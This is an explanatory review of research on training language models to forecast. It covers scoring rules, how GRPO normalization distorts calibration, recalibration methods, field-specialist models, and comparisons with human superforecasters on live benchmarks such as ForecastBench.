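Open-ended questions need a different reward because they have no list of possible answers. Chandak and colleagues' model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. Its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. The model maximizes its average reward by reporting its true confidence, but a guess with a 10% chance of being right then gets only 0.01 on average, and answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence gets 0. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown"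 to about 40% of questions. The researchers then added one point for every correct answer, which raises the average reward for the 10% guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so reporting true confidence still maximizes the average reward. A model rewarded only for correct answers was so poorly calibrated that it scored worse than it would have with 0% confidence in every answer.

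The last step is to update the model. A forecast's raw score depends partly on how predictable the event was, so it is a poor guide to which reasoning was good. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) therefore has the model attempt each question 4 to 16 times in these experiments. The attempts differ because the model chooses words partly at random. GRPO subtracts the question's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

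Suppose that four attempts give 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and that events like this one happen 60% of the time. With the Brier score as the reward, the adjustments are:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.10 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.02 |

Any single outcome favors one of the extreme forecasts, but over many similar questions the honest forecast of 60% gets the strongest push.

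### Why dividing by the spread distorts probabilities

After subtracting the average, standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so that every question has about the same influence on training. This would do no harm in the example above, because the rewards are equally spread out whether or not the event happens. But when the attempts cluster on one side of 50%, the spread differs between the two outcomes.

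Suppose the true probability is 80% and the attempts give 70%, 80% and 90%:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.043 | +0.157 | −0.003 | −0.81 |
| 80% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.17 |
| 90% | +0.037 | −0.163 | −0.003 | +0.64 |

Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes training favor a forecast of 90% instead of the correct 80%. The three rewards are close together when the event happens (a standard deviation of 0.033) and far apart when it doesn't (0.131), so the division magnifies them about four times as much when the event happens. As a result, the surprises that should teach the model caution lose most of their weight.

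Ye and colleagues worked out which probability the model is pushed towards when a question can have any number of outcomes. If q is an outcome's true probability and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, then for large groups

target = (q/σ) ÷ (sum of q/σ over all outcomes)

(The full formula adds a small constant to each σ.) In the example, q/σ is about 24.2 for the event happening and 1.5 for it not happening, so the target is about 94%. The target equals the true probability only if σ is the same for every outcome.

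The error can then compound, since more extreme forecasts change the spreads again. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, simulated questions with known probabilities and found that models trained with standard GRPO ended up giving the most extreme forecasts available, 1% or 99%. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with division by the spread and 0.036 without it, though accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%).

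With three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or move them between outcomes, but in Ye and colleagues' experiments it made them too extreme. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, with and without the division. With the log score as the reward, the final Brier score, summed over all outcomes, was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The two versions' top choices were right about equally often, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed the damage. Under Murphy's formula, the damage was mainly miscalibration.

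### What training achieved

None of the main forecasting projects divides forecasting by domain. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report one of the clearest results in *Future-as-Label*. They trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news, then tested it on later events. Some of the test questions were generated the same way, and others were written by people on Metaculus.

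| Test questions | Model | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 generated from news | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| 500 generated from news | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| 500 generated from news | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| 293 from Metaculus | Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| 293 from Metaculus | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| 293 from Metaculus | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |

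The trained model beat a model from the same family about seven times its size. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely helped, so the gain didn't come from smoothing out random variation. But the untrained model was hardly better than always forecasting 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, so it had a lot of room for improvement.

Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster from an even smaller model, Qwen3-8B. On 302 open-ended questions from news outlets they hadn't used in training, it had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times as large, although a few larger models gave more correct answers. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b did much better than OpenForecaster.

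In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event happen before this date?" Search agents had already gathered the evidence for each question, so the training covered only the final forecast. Mantic measured the result with Metaculus's baseline score, a log score rescaled so that always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Always forecasting the previous tournament's base rate would have earned 22.3.

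Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the test. This means the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to what actually happened rose from about 65% to 69%. Mantic's research and software tools helped more than training did. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the trained model still scored below the untrained model that had them.

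I would give the comparison with Gemini slightly less weight, because the training questions date from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions from the second quarter of 2025. Some of the training material is newer than the test and may include the outcomes of test events, while the general-purpose models' knowledge ended before the test began.

Mantic also looked for the best combination of five forecasts, which turned out to be two from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The fine-tuned model got a 40% share because its errors differed from the others', whereas Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made such similar forecasts that combining them helped little. Removing Grok 4 hurt the combination most, followed by removing the fine-tuned model. Mantic seems to have chosen the weights on the same questions it scored, so they might not be the best ones for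 new questions.

Ye and colleagues let the model do its own searching during training and had it forecast each event on several dates, using only the articles available by each date. All the training dates came before the test period of March to May 2026, so their test avoids the timing problem in Mantic's. On 230 Polymarket events, training cut GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of events where its top choice was correct from 41.6% to 50.5%. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, scored 0.624 with the same search tools.

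The market still forecast clearly better than the trained model. On a geometric average, the untrained model gave the actual outcome about half the probability that the market did, and the trained model gave it about two-thirds of the market's probability.

Training on several dates for each event also helped. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, and the difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Because the version trained on several dates also had almost four times as many distinct situations in its training data, its advantage doesn't necessarily match the finding that good human forecasters update often. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next didn't help.

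Developers have since released stronger general-purpose models than those in these comparisons, so "level with the best models" was true only when each study appeared. The newer releases matter less for the before-and-after comparisons, though a stronger starting model may gain less from training.

### What the models learned

The Brier scores don't show whether training improved calibration or discrimination. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested two of the trained models for both on 1,614 newer questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Most of the gain was in calibration. They measured discrimination as the chance that a model had given an event that happened a higher probability than one that didn't, as Mandel and Barnes did for intelligence analysts. Turtel and colleagues' training raised discrimination only from 66.1% to 67.7% but cut the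 ECE from 0.111 to 0.046. OpenForecaster's training raised discrimination from 63.3% to 66.3% and cut the ECE from 0.164 to 0.084.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether training improved the model's searching or its use of evidence. They saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then had both models forecast from each set. Given the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Replacing the untrained model's articles with the trained model's improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Training therefore improved the model's searching a little and its ability to turn evidence into probabilities much more. The trained model was still 0.035 better with no articles, so some of what it learned was a better default forecast.

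### Recalibration as a cheaper alternative

If training mostly fixes calibration, a developer might do nearly as well by correcting the model's probabilities afterwards. The most common method, Platt scaling, converts a probability p to log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), multiplies them by a, adds b, and converts the result back to a probability. The developer chooses a and b to fit past forecasts whose outcomes are known. Mandel and Barnes applied the same formula, with b = 0, to the Canadian analysts' forecasts. A value of a below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a negative b lowers all of them. With a = 0.6 and b = −0.5, for example, 80% becomes 58% but 20% barely changes, which would suit a model whose high forecasts are too high and whose low ones are about right.

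Metaculus fitted Platt scaling to the forecasts AI systems made in two of its quarterly tournaments. The Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. These gains are much smaller than those from training, but Platt scaling takes almost no compute and doesn't require access to the model.

The correction has to be fitted to data. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed value of *a*, the square root of 3, on the theory that language models hedge towards 50%. This turns 70% into about 81%. The Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The models that Dai and colleagues tested were overconfident, so this correction would have moved their forecasts in the wrong direction. One correction may also not suit every kind of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a version of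 Platt scaling with a separate adjustment for each of ForecastBench's nine question sources.

Platt scaling also can't improve discrimination, because it keeps forecasts in the same order (as long as a is positive). In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), scaling greatly reduced calibration error but left the ranking almost unchanged. *CHAIN* (2026) compares six such corrections with a system that weighs causal evidence while it forecasts. The best correction was temperature scaling (Platt scaling without b), but the system's Brier score was still about 0.036 better.

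Dai and colleagues built a calibrator, a small language model that corrects a larger model's forecasts. It reads the question along with the forecast, so it can raise one 30% forecast and lower another, which can change the order of the forecasts. They trained it on outcomes and on the spread of human forecasts for each question. In the table, discrimination is the measure from the previous part, and isotonic regression replaces probabilities with observed frequencies while keeping their order. The forecasting-trained version of Qwen3-32B is Turtel and colleagues' model, and the forecasting-trained version of Qwen3-8B is OpenForecaster.

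| Method | 32B: discrimination | 32B: ECE | 32B: Brier | 8B: discrimination | 8B: ECE | 8B: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.661 | 0.111 | 0.158 | 0.633 | 0.164 | 0.185 |
| Platt scaling | 0.661 | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.633 | 0.094 | 0.151 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.662 | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.638 | 0.054 | 0.141 |
| Forecasting training | 0.677 | 0.046 | 0.137 | 0.663 | 0.084 | 0.157 |
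| Dai and colleagues' calibrator | 0.686 | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.673 | 0.050 | 0.137 |

Isotonic regression, a standard statistical method, matched forecasting training on the larger model and beat it on the smaller one. The calibrator did better than both. The trained models with the calibrator scored 0.132 and 0.136, only 0.001 better than the untrained models with the same calibrator, so on this test training added almost nothing beyond the calibrator.

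I don't think this settles the matter, because the models apparently answered without any news articles. Ye and colleagues' trained model gained most when it had evidence to read, and a test without evidence can't measure that skill. The calibrator may also be doing some forecasting. Given only the question, with no forecast to correct, it scored 0.140, better than Qwen3-32B's uncorrected 0.158, probably because it had learned how often various kinds of events asked about on Metaculus and Polymarket happen.

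Another option is to ignore the stated probability and look inside the model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis had trained to forecast, and found it overconfident. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. So even after training with rewards, the model contained information that could have made its stated confidence better calibrated.

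### Does better calibration carry over to other questions?

There is some evidence that the gains from training carry over to other kinds of questions. Turtel and colleagues' model trained on machine-written questions and got better at human-written ones. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on three tests that don't involve forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (an exam covering many subjects). This suggests that OpenForecaster learned something general about how likely its answers are to be right.

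However, the type of training question matters. Chandak and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 20,000 questions. Training on yes-or-no questions hardly improved open-ended forecasts, and training on open-ended questions didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts. Training on a mixture improved both. OpenForecaster was trained on a mixture that was mostly open-ended. After training, it did better on most consistency checks, but its probabilities for an event happening and not happening were further from adding up to 100%, by 46% on one measure.

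Ye and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied OpenForecaster's training method to GLM-4.5-Air. The model's Brier score improved on the FutureX benchmark, from 0.612 to 0.583, but worsened on their Polymarket events, from 0.731 to 0.765. Part of the decline may come from the answer format, since a model trained to give one answer and one probability has to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options. The trained model also searched less than the untrained one, because its training had always supplied the articles.

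The hardest test came from Dai and colleagues, who took the models and corrections from the table above and applied them to 3,208 questions from Kalshi:

| Method | 32B: ECE | 32B: Brier | 8B: ECE | 8B: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.097 | 0.238 | 0.116 | 0.258 |
| Platt scaling | 0.148 | 0.251 | 0.146 | 0.258 |
| Forecasting training | 0.159 | 0.258 | 0.093 | 0.244 |
| Dai and colleagues' calibrator | 0.059 | 0.228 | 0.061 | 0.235 |

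Turtel and colleagues' model was now worse calibrated than the model it started from, and slightly worse than always predicting 50%. OpenForecaster kept a modest advantage. Platt scaling made calibration worse for both models. Only the calibrator, which reads the question, clearly helped both.

A change in base rates is a likely reason. After Platt scaling, the models were right on about 83% of the Metaculus and Polymarket questions but only 60% of the Kalshi questions, which suggests that the first set had many more events that didn't happen. A correction fitted to that set would lower most forecasts, and it would lower them too far on Kalshi. Training on outcomes can have the same effect. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration under such shifts as an open problem. Until it is solved, a developer who moves a trained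 model to a new source of questions should first check its calibration on questions from that source with known answers.

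## Experiments that train language models on one field

Several research teams have trained language models on questions from a single field and compared them with general-purpose models. In most of these experiments, the specialist was better calibrated than the general-purpose model as released. But recalibrating the general-purpose model on past outcomes from the same field seems to remove most of that advantage. The specialist sometimes still has better discrimination, but this mostly doesn't extend to neighboring fields.

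### Company risks

Public companies in the United States must disclose the risks to their business to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they seldom give probabilities. In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn these disclosures into questions, such as whether the betting company DraftKings would report by June 30, 2025 that a new state ban had ended its operations in any state. They then used the same model to judge each outcome from the company's later filings.

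The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 5,609 questions, with the Brier score as the reward. They tested it on 500 questions from filings made after those used for training.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.1979 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 | 0.1986 | 0.081 |
| Always the training base rate (32.9%) | 0.2238 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.2381 | 0.142 |

(The ECE for the base rate is the gap between 32.9% and the 33.8% of test questions that ended in yes.)

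The trained model and GPT-5 effectively tied on the Brier score, with a gap of only 0.0007 on 500 questions. But GPT-5 was much worse calibrated, so it probably made up the difference through better discrimination. Murphy's formula gives a rough estimate of how much. The uncertainty term is 0.224 for both models, and the miscalibration term is at least the square of the ECE, so discrimination is at least 0.032 for GPT-5 and at least 0.027 for the trained model. The trained model could still have better discrimination if it had large calibration errors in a few bins, but GPT-5 most likely separated likely from unlikely events at least as well. If so, a recalibrated GPT-5 would score about 0.192 and beat the trained model.

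With 500 questions in five equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.035 by chance, so a test of this size could hardly show better calibration than the specialist's.

Results varied by type of risk. The trained model scored 0.109 on legal and regulatory events and 0.253 on revenue and sales, where it did slightly worse than the untrained model and worse than always forecasting 50%. Turtel and colleagues think legal events are easier to forecast because filings report them more clearly. They may be right, but they don't give the base rate for each category, so the score on legal events may be lower only because those events were rarer.

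Gemini settled the outcomes from company disclosures, and a risk can materialize without the company reporting it, so the model learned to forecast what Gemini would find in the disclosures. The model also had thousands of examples showing how often the answer to Gemini's questions is yes. GPT-5 didn't have these examples, so some of the model's better calibration may come from familiarity with Gemini's questions.

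### Supply chain shocks

In April 2026, three of the same researchers applied the method to international trade in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026). They used a monthly index of supply disruptions for 25 countries and 88 products, and defined a shock as a monthly rise of more than one standard deviation of past changes. For furniture in October 2025, for example, the index was 0.53, and a rise of more than 0.35 would have counted as a shock.

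The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025 and tested it on 452 questions from the next four months. The model received recent news and the current and previous values of the index. The researchers also counted how many shocks followed the highest tenth of each model's forecasts (46 questions).

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Shocks among its 46 highest forecasts |
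|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trained | 0.0791 | 0.053 | 16 |
| Always the training base rate (14.9%) | 0.0952 | 0.045 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.1203 | 0.130 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 0.1433 | 0.174 | 6 |

(Turtel and colleagues describe the fall in ECE from training as "nearly 70%" in one place and "nearly 80%" in another. Their own table gives 70%. The sentence with the higher figure also appears in the company risk paper, where it is correct.)

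Training lowered the Brier score by 0.064, but always forecasting the base rate of 14.9% would have achieved three-quarters of that improvement. This constant forecast was also slightly better calibrated than the trained model, even though the rate of shocks fell to 10.4% in the test months.

GPT-5 could have worked out a decent base rate from the question. If monthly changes follow a bell curve around zero, a rise of more than one standard deviation happens about 16% of the time. Always forecasting 16% would have scored 0.096, better than GPT-5's 0.120.

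The training seems to have taught this kind of reasoning. Turtel and colleagues had a language model check the written explanations. The share that mentioned a base rate rose from 9% to 50%, and the share that assumed some pattern over time, such as a return to normal after a rise, rose from 25% to 96%. In one example, the trained model calculated a probability of 16% assuming that changes average zero and 35% assuming that the last rise would repeat. After reading the news, it settled on 30%.

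The other quarter of the improvement came from discrimination. Picking 46 questions at random would have caught about five shocks. GPT-5 and the untrained model did no better than that, but the trained model caught 16.

However, the 452 test questions provide less evidence than 452 independent questions would. They cover the same 113 countries and products in four consecutive months, and one event, such as a new tariff, can raise many of the indexes together. The researchers also didn't compare the model with a formula fitted to the index's past values, the kind of method that beat Tetlock's political experts. Much of the trained model's skill may come from the index values in the prompt, with the news adding little.

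A study of stock-market risk shows why such a rival matters. In *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, Mohanty (2026) had a general-purpose OpenAI model rate each day's headlines by their importance for US stocks. He combined the ratings with a standard measure of the risk that option prices imply to forecast the next day's risk for two funds in two ways. When he fitted the combination on 2022 data, the best weight for the ratings was zero in all four forecasts, so the 856 later ratings he had already paid for couldn't affect them. Allowing negative weights didn't produce a reliable gain either. Simply counting the headlines improved one forecast and made two worse.

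Everyone who worked on the company risk and supply chain models is employed by Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the technology, though the team has published both sets of test questions so that others can check the scores. The comparison with GPT-5 is a more important weakness, because Turtel and colleagues had thousands of training outcomes but did not use them in either study to recalibrate GPT-5 or tell it the base rate. GPT-5 is also several releases old.

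### General-purpose models with the same help

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* provides the missing comparison in biology. A team at the company Edison Scientific collected hypotheses that scientists had already tested, such as that a drug makes a particular gene more active in one kind of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, the model received up to 16 related experimental results and estimated the probability that the experiment testing the hypothesis had supported it.

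The questions came from three areas: the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and traits. Each area had 32,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions. The team trained three versions of Qwen3-30B. One computes a probability directly from the model's internal activity, one states a probability immediately, and one writes out its reasoning first.

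They then used Platt scaling on every model, specialist or not, fitting the correction on half of each area's test questions and applying it to the other half. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a true hypothesis got a higher probability than a false one, and calibration error is a version of ECE that doesn't use bins.

| Model | Discrimination | Calibration error, as released | Calibration error, recalibrated | Brier, as released | Brier, recalibrated |
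|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, computed probability | 82.0% | 0.066 | 0.021 | 0.177 | 0.171 |
| Specialist, immediate answer | 77.3% | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Specialist, reasoning first | 73.3% | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.2% | 0.239 | 0.031 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 0.260 | 0.024 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained, reasoning first | 70.4% | 0.270 | 0.028 | 0.297 | 0.215 |

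As released, the general-purpose models were so badly calibrated that they scored worse than always forecasting 50%. Recalibration removed nearly all of their calibration error and closed about 70% of the gap in Brier score between Claude Opus 5 and the best specialist. The remaining gap, about 0.03, comes from the specialist's better discrimination. Only two of the three specialists have this advantage. The third, which reasons before answering, ended up level with GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly behind Claude.

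The design of the test makes the general-purpose models look worse than they are. The team balanced the questions so that half the hypotheses were true, but in the source data only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and only about 10% of the gene and cell combinations show a gene that the cells need. The general-purpose models' probabilities were too low on average, which is the error a balanced test would produce in a model whose estimates reflected how rarely such hypotheses succeed. Telling the models to start from 50% helped their calibration a little but hurt their discrimination. The specialists learned the 50% rate from their training, so without recalibration they would probably assign far too high a probability to a typical untested hypothesis.

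The team also split the questions at random instead of by date, so some test answers appeared as evidence in the training questions. This affected 53% of the test questions on genetic variants. Removing all the affected questions changed the specialists' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, which suggests memorization wasn't the main reason for their lead.

When the researchers asked each model which experiment to look at next, the specialist chose no better than the others. But when a program used the specialist's probabilities to estimate how much each experiment would reveal, the program's first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best general-purpose model's pick. The researchers didn't run the program on a recalibrated general-purpose model, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is due to the specialist.

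### Outside the field of training

The biology team also trained the version with computed probabilities on two areas and tested it on the third to measure how much of the benefit of full training remained.

| Area left out of training | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects on genes | 86% | 10% | 0.254 |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 64% | 0% | 0.234 |
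| Genetic variants and traits | 58% | −7% | 0.299 |

The specialist kept most of its calibration but essentially none of its extra ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. In two of the three areas, it did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The calibration result may also be too favorable, because every area had the same base rate of 50%. A forecasting model described in the previous section lost its calibration when it was applied to Kalshi, where the base rate seems to have been different.

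Tetlock's political experts, by contrast, forecast about as well outside their specialties as inside them. The likely reason for the difference is that a well-read expert on one region knows a good deal about the others, while knowing which genes a drug affects helps little in judging a genetic variant.

*Pinocchio* (2026) reports a similar split for a small model that estimates how likely another model's answers are to be right. On subjects left out of its training, the small model's ECE was 0.271. Platt scaling fitted on about 100 answers from the new subject cut this to 0.050 but didn't restore the lost discrimination. So a developer may need only about 100 known outcomes to fix calibration in a new field, but far more to gain discrimination there.

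The correction needs to match the field of the questions. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics.

### Predicting which research idea will work

Training on a field's outcomes can also make calibration worse if the reward does not depend on probabilities. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained small models to judge which of two research methods would score higher on a given benchmark. They took 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, mostly in language processing, and removed results and names from the descriptions. The test set had 869 pairs.

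The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the better method both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-8B scored 20% before this training, partly because it often favored whichever method came first. Training on the correct answers raised its score to 77%, compared with 61% for GPT-5. Giving GPT-5 three worked examples didn't help.

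Some of this may come from another base rate, since the newer method won more than three times as often as the older one in the training pairs. The descriptions had no dates, but a reader can often guess a method's age from what it uses. The trained model was right on 85% of the pairs where the newer method won and 70% of those where the older one did, so it had learned to do more than pick the newer method.

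On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the same model tied with GPT-5 at 46%. Of the four versions trained with rewards, two did a little better (48% and 49%), one scored the same and one did worse (41%). The best of the four also scored 67% on another team's test set, where GPT-4.1 with a search tool had scored 51%. That is a better sign of transfer than the biology results.

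Calibration is a different story. These figures come from the probabilities that Qwen3-8B assigned internally to its two possible answers:

| Version | Brier score | ECE | Gap in the worst bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.094 | 0.28 |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.168 | 0.139 | 0.19 |
| Trained with rewards (four versions) | 0.176–0.219 | 0.158–0.201 | 0.31–0.55 |

Training improved the Brier score but worsened the expected calibration error. Mule and colleagues call the version trained on correct answers the best calibrated overall because they count the Brier score as a measure of calibration. In the versions trained with rewards, confidence and accuracy differed by 31 to 55 percentage points in the worst bin, though a single bin may hold few answers. The reward was 3 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence, so it did not discourage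 overconfidence.

This is close to the worked example in the first section, where the specialist knows more but is overconfident. Recalibration would probably help, but the researchers didn't try it. They also didn't measure GPT-5's calibration, so their study can't show which of the two models is better calibrated.

### Training on a field's texts

Researchers have rarely tested how reading a field's papers, the most obvious way to specialize, affects calibration. An early experiment, BrainBench, tested both human specialists and a specialist model. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 summaries of neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with the main result changed. The task was to pick the real one.

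The 171 neuroscientists were right 63% of the time. Those who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on a question were right 66% of the time. Fifteen language models, all now outdated, averaged 81%. Fine-tuning a small model, Mistral-7B, on 1.3 billion tokens (words and word fragments) from 100 neuroscience journals raised its accuracy by 3 percentage points, or about six questions.

Luo and colleagues call both the experts and the models calibrated because their more confident answers were more often right, but that is discrimination. They measured a model's confidence by the difference in perplexity (how unexpected a text is to the model) between the two versions of a summary. That difference isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with how often the model was right. BrainBench therefore doesn't show whether training on neuroscience papers improved calibration.

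The test may not measure neuroscience knowledge alone either. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that small models trained on scientific text in reverse order matched or beat the human experts. The models may be picking up patterns in how scientists write up results, which people reading for meaning would miss. The correlation between which questions were hard for the models and which were hard for the experts was only 0.15. Their judgments are therefore good candidates for combining, and *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* later tried this on 100 similar questions written by GPT-4.

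Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, notes that developers have fine-tuned language models to predict the results of clinical trials, but knows of no such study that reports a Brier score or a calibration plot. Nearly all of them measure only discrimination, so there is little evidence from this work that medical training makes a model better calibrated.

Fezzi's own experiment used general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, to forecast whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would be completed or stopped early. The specialist was a set of decision trees fitted to the outcomes of 1,691 earlier trials. Claude scored 0.101 and the specialist 0.159 (lower is better), while always forecasting the earlier trials' base rate scored 0.193. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.223, worse than the base rate, because it answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials.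 Platt scaling improved its score to 0.148, slightly better than the recalibrated specialist's 0.155.

However, the general-purpose models had an unfair advantage. Even with the title, registry number and enrollment removed, they could give the exact registry number of 43–69% of the trials, so they may have remembered many of the outcomes. Their discrimination fell from 77–92% on the original test to 57–72% on 136 trials that reached a final status after GPT-5.5's training data ended.

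The specialist relied on a number that hints at the outcome. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who actually enrolled, which is smaller if the trial stopped early. Without the enrolled number, the specialist did slightly worse than the base rate (0.197), and the planned number didn't help. A language model fine-tuned on the registry's current records would learn the same shortcut. It would do well on finished trials but lose most of its skill on new ones, for which only the planned number exists.

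## Live contests between AI systems and human forecasters

In a live contest, everyone forecasts before the event happens, so a model can't remember the outcome, as the models in the cancer-trial test may have done. Metaculus (2026) reviewed claims that language models match the best human forecasters and found that most rested on past events. One system narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, but an informal check on other questions didn't reproduce the result. Asking models to pretend they don't know what happened doesn't solve the problem. The review cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers tried this.

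The two main live contests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, cover many subjects and do not recruit specialists in any of them. They can therefore show how AI generalists compare with the best human generalists, but not whether a subject specialist would beat either.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench in rounds of 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two halves.

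The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, while AI systems answer new questions in every round. ForecastBench compares forecasts about different events by subtracting the market's Brier score on each market question from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives the figures as of August 2026. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved, the 39 superforecasters' combined forecast scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. The best AI system, from the company Cassi, beat the market by 0.0220 on later questions.

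The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%. These results don't prove equality, because a real gap could go undetected, and the institute notes that the margins of error are wide.

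Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because many concern one-off events, while doing well on dataset questions mostly takes looking up data and working out base rates. On dataset questions alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results.

Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts were two years old and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, with little updating. Despite the company's commercial interest, both points are fair. Teams did better than individuals in the Good Judgment Project. People can also use AI now, and an AI assistant improved forecasting accuracy by 24–28% in a study of 991 people cited by Metaculus. Superforecasters working as they do today would probably beat their 2024 scores. The institute announced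 a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but the results don't seem to be out as of early December.

Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. One correct forecast is weak evidence of an advantage.

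### Beating the price

ForecastBench's question sets include the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a forecaster could do fairly well by copying it. Dominus tested 527 forecasters who each had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

This test was slightly harder than beating the price forecasters saw, because ForecastBench compares them with the price on the day forecasts are due. That newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the older one. The test is reasonable for a system with web access, which could look up the newer price.

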